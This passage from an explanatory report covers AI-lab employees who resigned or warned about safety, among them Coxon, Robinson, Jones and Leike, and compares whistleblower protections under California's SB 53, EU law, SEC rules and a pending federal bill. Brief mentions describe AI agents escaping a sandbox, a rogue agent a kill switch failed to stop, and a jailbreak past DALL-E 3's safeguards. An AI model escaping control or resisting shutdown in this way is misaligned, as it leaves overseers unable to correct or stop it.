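The Hindustan Times profile traces that week's global debate to Coxon, but also says he set off concerns that had already built up. The dates support the second description. In July, six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was discussing a bill on catastrophic risks. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August because of the Hugging Face breach. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, one day after the thread, so the legislature must have passed it before Coxon posted.

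Coxon probably affected the timing and size of the response. The Straits Times notes that it was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff, and drew in lawmakers who don't usually take part in debates about AI. It is harder to tell whether Amodei would have published his essay, with its promise of embedded evaluators, without the resignation. He had already said in January that he would support a pause if every rival joined it. But he made the promise four days after one of his researchers had accused the company of irresponsibility and other staff had agreed in public, which gave him an obvious reason to announce something.

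Federal law moved more slowly than the headlines. Two months after the thread, the FRONTIER Act's two authors still hadn't agreed on its text.

### The man who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 received less attention than Coxon's, but he had been much closer to the company's safety assessments. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

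Robinson explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and failing to take the care he believed was necessary. He blamed a culture of confident people who expect to solve problems as they arise. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when something goes wrong. Robinson thought this had been acceptable for weaker models but that "the time for trial and error is over".

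According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, the employee wanted frontier developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. The aviation comparison is a good one, although the history of the 737 MAX suggests that layers of checks can fail when the manufacturer employs the people responsible for several of them.

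OpenAI replied that it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done so, as its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra showed, but the best-known pauses came after accidents, which is the pattern Robinson was complaining about.

He cited accidents that were already public, including the Hugging Face breach and, more recently, a kill switch that failed to stop a rogue agent. News reports of the essay don't mention any false or misleading statements in the safety reports he oversaw. Readers of OpenAI's system cards can therefore take his essay as a warning about how the company works, but not as a reason to disbelieve any particular card.

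Robinson acknowledged the case for staying and fighting for change from the inside, but said the speed of the company's work made this nearly impossible, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing image generators in his own time when he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. When he got no satisfactory answer, he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did.

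In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI said that the technique he had found didn't bypass its safety systems. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer would produce sexualised pictures of women when asked for a picture of a car accident, and would show teenagers with assault rifles, although Microsoft was marketing it as suitable for everyone. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, or at least to change the age rating.

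Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees who tested its products. CNBC then published examples of the images, and by 8 March the company had blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about. It did not withdraw the product, and other prompts still produced violent or sexual images.

Jones succeeded where more senior people had not, because anyone could type the same words and see similar pictures. Microsoft couldn't plausibly call the problem a difference of opinion, and blocking a few phrases took very little effort. The same method would not work for a weapons test on an unreleased model, because no journalist could repeat the test.

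### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI's vice-president of product policy opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT have erotic conversations with users the company believed to be over 18. She also doubted that the company was doing enough to block material that sexually exploits children, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute the following month.

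OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Neither has published evidence that would let outsiders judge whose account is right.

The order of events is weak evidence of retaliation by itself. A head of product policy objects to products as part of the job, so almost any dismissal from that role will follow an objection. But a company that wanted to remove a critic would be unlikely to give the criticism as its reason. Both accounts could also be partly right, if a colleague made a genuine complaint at a time that suited the company.

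In March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. Other staff and some investors had also raised concerns by then, so she was not solely responsible for the delay, but it suggests her objections were reasonable.

### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Ten well-known cases are too few to show what usually happens to people who speak out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004, and worked out who had exposed each one.

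Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed about 13 per cent.

The insiders often suffered for coming forward. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pressured them to leave or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many others kept their names secret. Given these consequences, Dyck and colleagues were surprised that any employees came forward.

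Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, a whistleblower can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. One of the New York council's proposals would also give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies.

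These figures have limits, because the study could include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, and the 82 per cent comes from the employees' own accounts. Fraud is also illegal, so an employee has a specific accusation to make and an authority to report it to. Leike, Coxon and Robinson complained mostly about lawful decisions. Employees who believe that a company is legally taking a terrible risk have less protection and no prospect of a reward, which may be why so many of them resign before they speak.

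### Comparing the results

The table lists the cases in order of date. The last column records what came next, which the employee did not necessarily cause.

| Person | Company | Date | Route | Claim | Company's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | Resigned, then spoke | Competition may make dangerous AI impossible to stop | It remained committed to a responsible approach | Worldwide attention; no known change at Google |
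| Shane Jones | Microsoft | December 2023 to March 2024 | Complained internally, then to officials | Image generator produced violent and sexual pictures | It had robust internal channels | Microsoft blocked several prompts within days |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Resigned with a public statement | Products came before safety | Altman agreed there was more to do | OpenAI disbanded his team and created a safety committee |
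| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | Resigned with a public essay | No developer is ready for AGI | It supported his decision | OpenAI split up his team; he founded an institute for AI auditing |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Left November 2024, spoke January 2025 | Resigned, then spoke | The race to AGI is a very risky gamble | No prominent reply | No known change |
| Vice-president of product policy | OpenAI | January 2026 | Dismissed after objecting internally | "Adult mode" and child protection needed more care | It dismissed her for discrimination, which she denies | OpenAI later put the feature on hold |
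| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Resigned with a public letter | The world is in peril | It was grateful for his work | No known change |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | Resigned with a newspaper essay | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to manipulate users | Advertising won't affect answers | OpenAI went ahead |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Resigned with a public thread | Developers are gambling with people's lives | Amodei mostly agreed | Calls for new laws; industry leaders backed slower development |
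| David Robinson | OpenAI | October 2026 | Resigned with a magazine essay | OpenAI's culture is too hasty | It pauses when it needs to | No specific change announced |

Jones's complaint had the clearest effect on a product, though a small one. In the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI also acted quickly, changing its terms within days of the contracts appearing in the press. In both cases the company couldn't dispute the evidence, and the remedy was easy to adopt.

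Resignations have mostly changed the public argument rather than company practice. Leike's may be an exception, because OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee 11 days after his statement. But the company was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements, so it had several reasons to look more careful.

Hubinger and Marks instead agreed publicly with a departing critic and stayed in their jobs. No one has reported that Anthropic punished either of them. An employee who can do this keeps access to the company's systems and some influence over its decisions, and can correct the record if the company later misdescribes its position. But this depends on the employer's tolerance, and researchers at OpenAI may have concluded from that autumn's dismissals that their company would not tolerate it.

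### How far to trust people who leave

Former employees know better than any outsider what their managers said in meetings, how much computing power a safety team received and whether anyone read its reports. They have no comparable advantage in predicting what AI will do in 2030.

Some former employees who criticize AI companies have interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and his statement helped that competitor, which markets itself on safety. Brundage's institute benefits if governments require audits. A resentful employee may also remember events unfairly. None of this makes a claim false, and several other people supported Leike's complaint about computing power. But it does mean that readers should give more weight to statements that a former employee's new employer would prefer not to hear, such as Coxon's criticism of Anthropic, the company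 he had chosen for its safety record.

Leaving a frontier developer can be expensive, and that cost makes a departing employee's warning more believable. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose money when he refused OpenAI's exit terms. But the cost varies widely. A researcher with rare skills can find another well-paid job in days, and an employee whose shares have already vested may lose little by leaving.

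Those who speak publicly are also a very unusual group among the thousands of people who work at these companies. Employees who think the precautions are adequate have little reason to say so publicly, and some who are worried keep quiet because they need the salary or a visa. Others leave without comment. The known resignations could therefore reflect the views of a small minority or of most employees. Marks's remark about seniority points towards the second possibility, but only an anonymous survey with a good response rate could settle the question.

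### What departures do to the teams left behind

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety before a series of departures in 2024, and that roughly half had left by August. He couldn't give everyone's reasons, but he described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

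One departure can also lead to others. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about Microsoft's test in India, left OpenAI within weeks of Brundage's departure. She told colleagues that she no longer saw a place for her kind of work there, and that losing so many people who had shaped the company's culture had unsettled her.

In 2026 OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, as well as Robinson. But Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* also lists the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers among that year's departures, so the safety departures may not all reflect disagreements about safety.

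When safety staff resign, who leaves may matter more than how many. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes those who would have complained most effectively. If ten members of a 30-person safety team think the company is moving too fast, and five of them resign while everyone else stays, the share of doubters drops from a third to a fifth. The next close decision about a threshold will then probably go the company's way more easily, even though nobody has dismissed a critic or put pressure on those who stayed.

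Some experts who leave an AI developer join organizations that can still act as a check on it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and joined METR, which Anthropic gave access to its internal systems in October. But the developer still loses someone who could have objected before a test began.

Robinson's departure is unusual in that outsiders can measure any harm it did. OpenAI published a system card for each launch he oversaw, and in the GPT-5.3-Codex card it disclosed successful jailbreaks and the lack of a robust test for autonomy. Anyone can compare those cards with the ones his successors write and see whether such admissions become rarer.

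## Legal protection for AI employees who report risks

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing people for making certain reports, usually reports that somebody has broken the law. These laws protect an accountant who reports false invoices much better than an AI researcher who reports that a model seems dangerous, because American law sets no general limit on how dangerous a model may be.

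The employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 argued, in a passage quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", when many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Federal civil servants are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety that breaks no law. No general federal law gives employees of private companies the same protection. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, most states also protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body.

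### What California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly fills this gap by protecting any "covered employee" of a frontier developer, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, probably doesn't, even though they may see a danger first. The act doesn't mention contractors or former employees. Its final wording is narrower than that of an earlier analysis for the California Legislature, which referred simply to an "employee".

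A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged many users to harm themselves would probably not meet this definition, because each death would be a separate incident.

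The employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself. For example, a company violates the act if it ignores its own official framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risks. Such a violation may be easier to report because the employee doesn't need to estimate casualties, but what counts as a violation depends partly on what the company has promised. When OpenAI named a less detailed document as its official framework in May 2026, it also reduced the number of promises that its employees could report it for breaking.

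The act allows covered employees to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish anyone for making these reports or use a contract to prevent them. It must also remind covered employees of their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing every year.

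The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and each quarter they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This gives directors information that might otherwise never reach them. At OpenAI, however, Zico Kolter chairs the committee that can halt a release but is not allowed to sit on the company's board, so the act doesn't guarantee that he sees the reports.

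An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can award legal fees and temporarily block a dismissal. When deciding whether to issue such an order, it must consider whether the company's behaviour would frighten other employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

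The act is weaker on punishing retaliation. The attorney general's penalties apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a framework, but not to retaliation. The act also does not specify any damages, so an employee may have to rely on California's other employment laws for compensation.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right. An engineer who trains models is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its official framework, but has no clear protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that doesn't involve a broken rule.

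Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes SB 53's secure internal channel and its requirement to tell employees about their rights. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the act a step in the right direction but prefers a federal bill that would protect more people for a wider range of reports. Limiting protection to safety staff is the hardest part of SB 53 to defend, because an engineer who reports a danger to the attorney general puts a company's legitimate secrets at no more risk than a safety researcher who does the same.

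### The same warning to three different people

Suppose a researcher at a Californian developer tests models for hacking ability. She finds that agents can escape their sandbox, and her managers decide to continue the test anyway. Whether SB 53 protects her depends on her job, the danger she reports, whom she tells, and the company's reason for any action it then takes against her.

Her job makes her a covered employee, and the attorney general is on the list of recipients. It is harder to show that the danger is large enough. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. She doesn't have to wait for a disaster, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that a similar escape could foreseeably cause one, perhaps because the agents could reach a hospital network or a power grid. If she also has evidence that her managers broke the company's official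 framework, she can report that as a violation whatever the likely damage. The company can't then lawfully dismiss her or enforce a confidentiality agreement against her for making the report.

Suppose she instead reports the danger to a METR researcher who works in the same building. SB 53 doesn't protect that disclosure, because METR is a private nonprofit with no authority over her. She would probably be protected if she told a tester from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce and so looks like a "federal authority". This is an odd result, because METR might understand the evidence better than the attorney general's office would.

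An AI company can permit an employee to talk to METR, as Anthropic has done for its staff, but it can withdraw that permission, and SB 53 would give her no right to continue. If she had also reported to the attorney general, that report would still be protected. The company could argue that it dismissed her only for talking to METR, as OpenAI did when it cited communication with METR to one of the researchers it dismissed in October, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for that conversation alone.

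SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who takes a warning to a journalist, even in an emergency or after officials have ignored the warning. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Federal labour law protects some conversations with reporters about pay and working conditions, but a model's danger to the public usually doesn't count as either. She could still resign and speak without revealing anything confidential, as Coxon did.

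### The European Union and the AI Office

The European Union also mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, but its law requires more AI safety work. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. An employee who thinks the company has neglected this work can therefore report a suspected breach even if nobody has been hurt. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

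The directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which should include many outside evaluators. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, which must normally give them feedback within three months.

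A person can also go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach properly. The researcher who spoke to a journalist might therefore have protection in Paris that she lacks in San Francisco. If an employer harms someone after a protected report, the directive treats the harm as retaliation unless the employer proves that it had proper grounds.

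In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool. People can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and answer officials' questions through an encrypted inbox. For the tool's first eight months, though, the directive did not protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

Each member country applies the directive through its own law, and the AI Act is too new for courts to have ruled on how the two apply together. A researcher in California could send a report to the AI Office, but European law would probably not help her against an American employer in an American court. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but a British law from 1998 protects some reports of danger to health or safety, even if no one has broken the law.

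### Securities law and companies that sell shares

American securities law protects a narrower kind of report but has much stronger rules on contracts that silence people. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the commission about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, and the SEC can act even if nobody stayed silent as a result. The rule also applies to private companies. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

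The group that complained to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024 accused the company of breaking this rule. According to the National Law Review, the complaint described non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, and a requirement that employees get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The consent requirement would have been especially harmful because employees would have had to warn the company before reporting it. OpenAI denies trying to prevent such reports, and its current policy doesn't require consent. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

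A report about a dangerous model is also a report about securities if the company has misled investors, for instance by telling them that it has contained a risk when its own tests show otherwise. This can happen at private companies too. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both sold shares to investors without being listed on a stock exchange.

Employees gain more protection when a company lists its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft already have this protection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have listed by November 2026, though OpenAI is reportedly planning to do so. A listed company must also describe major risks to its business in public filings, so an employee who knew that a filing misrepresented the company's safety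 tests could report a specific statement.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees nationwide. Two other Republicans and three Democrats cosponsored it. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs. It would protect them for reporting a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum death toll required.

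People could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. SB 53 has no rule against forced arbitration.

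Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year limit for bringing a claim. But that limit applies to lawsuits, and an employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor before suing. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that allows only 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies this, an employee who waited a year to complain could lose the right to sue.

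Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure skips a full debate and vote, but a single senator can block it. The attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Accounts of the attempt don't identify who objected. Earlier that month, Senator Rand Paul had objected to a different bill, blocking its passage by unanimous consent. That bill would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he argued Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement.

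The bill has support from both parties and, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 advocacy groups (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the protections' best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as essential.

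The most detailed proposals for improving the bill come from supporters who want it to go further. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object most strongly to "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could cite almost any response as a defence. They may overstate the burden, because the bill protects an employee who *reasonably believes* that the company failed to respond appropriately, even if that belief is wrong. But the phrase still gives employers another point to dispute, and removing it would do little harm.

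Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, including SB 53. Otherwise, a researcher who reported that a developer had broken its framework in California might have no federal protection. Another proposal would extend the bill to anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, including unpaid evaluators. Narrow coverage left many whistleblowers unprotected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under that act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress widened the act in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

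Several other proposed changes address what employees could lose by reporting risks. The bill provides double back pay but does not mention shares, which Gitau and colleagues say make up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, based on figures reported by employees. Courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares. Many researchers also depend on their employer for a visa, so losing their job could mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues would make immigration-related retaliation illegal and let affected workers stay while their cases continue.

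They would also ban contracts that discourage reporting, as the SEC already does, and fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion could then face a $200 million fine for retaliating against one employee. A fine that large would matter to a frontier developer, which could easily afford to pay double salary for a few years.

The most controversial proposal from Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They describe this as unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees can already go to the press in some circumstances. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. Extending that protection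 to private companies would still be a major change.

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to California's SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and doesn't appear to add employee protections. New York's general labour law already protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco for reporting a danger too small to count as catastrophic under SB 53.

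| | SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Pending | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| People covered | Staff responsible for the most serious risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Most people who learn of a breach through work |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only if catastrophic | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | Generally no, but the AI Act makes managing some risks a duty |
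| Report to officials | State attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress | National authorities or the AI Office |
| Private talk with an outside evaluator | No protection | No protection | No clear protection |
| Report to a journalist | No protection | No protection | Protection under certain conditions |

### When the employer gives another reason

An employee who meets every condition for legal protection must still show a link between their report and the company's action against them. Few employers admit to dismissing someone for raising concerns. They usually cite poor performance, a reorganisation or a breach of policy, and they hold most of the records that could show whether that explanation is true.

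The reason OpenAI dismissed the executive who opposed "adult mode" is disputed, and outsiders don't have the evidence to settle it. If she sued, a court could compare how OpenAI treated other employees accused of discrimination, and look at when managers first discussed dismissing her. SB 53 might not protect her, because erotic conversations with a chatbot aren't a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 could apply if she had reported conduct she reasonably believed was illegal.

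The California Legislature (2023) amended the Labor Code so that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected activities. The employer can defeat the presumption with evidence that it acted for another reason. The amendment refers to an older chapter of the code, which includes section 1102.5, but SB 53 put its protections in a new chapter. A safety researcher who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger may therefore not benefit from the presumption. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a similar presumption.

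Gathering evidence for a report can give a company a genuine reason to dismiss an employee. For example, an employee who copies test results to a personal device may break a security policy that the company enforces against everyone. Under SB 53, the company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the employee for copying the files even without the report. This is hard to prove, but a company with clear rules and a record of enforcing them could do it.

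Disputes over why an employee was dismissed can last for years. In 2012 the bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist who had complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS said it was cutting staff. In 2017 a jury sided with Murray under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires an employee to show that reporting was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that he didn't have to prove that UBS intended to retaliate, but in 2025 an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" too loosely to the jury. Murray's experience could reasonably discourage a researcher from reporting a dangerous model, even though the legal test is meant to favour employees.

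### Employers' objections

Employers' strongest objection to wider protection is that a report about a model's dangers might reveal trade secrets. OnLabor accepts that legislators must weigh this interest, but argues that the federal bill does so by limiting who may receive a report. SB 53 also guards against disclosure by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law and requiring the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. A 2016 federal law shields people who confidentially give trade secrets to officials to report a suspected violation of law.

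These safeguards answer the objection for reports to officials, but not for public disclosure, because nobody can make a published design secret again. Gitau and colleagues would let employees go public if they reasonably believed that official channels were futile, but a court could decide whether that belief was reasonable only after the disclosure. Legislators could reduce the risk by protecting people who publicly describe the danger but leave out technical details that readers don't need.

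Employers can also object that reports may weaken security. The federal bill would let an employee send information to any member of Congress, and not every congressional office is equipped to protect files that foreign spies want. A secure channel with trained staff would be safer, and Congress could require people to use it for technical material. But the bill would also protect people who report poor security. It could cover a memo like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to board members, if directors count as people who work for the company and have authority to fix the problem.

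The remaining objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. Some researchers at frontier developers think AI could kill everyone within a decade. If that belief were enough, an employee expecting to be fired for poor work could email a regulator about the danger and then claim protection. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have decades of experience with the standard and haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

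That experience comes mostly from government employees, and judges will find it harder to assess forecasts about AI than reports of a faulty bridge. But the word "specific" should exclude a general fear of the technology. An official can check an employee's report that a particular test is running without monitoring. The company can still dismiss an employee for poor work if it has good evidence, preferably from before the report.
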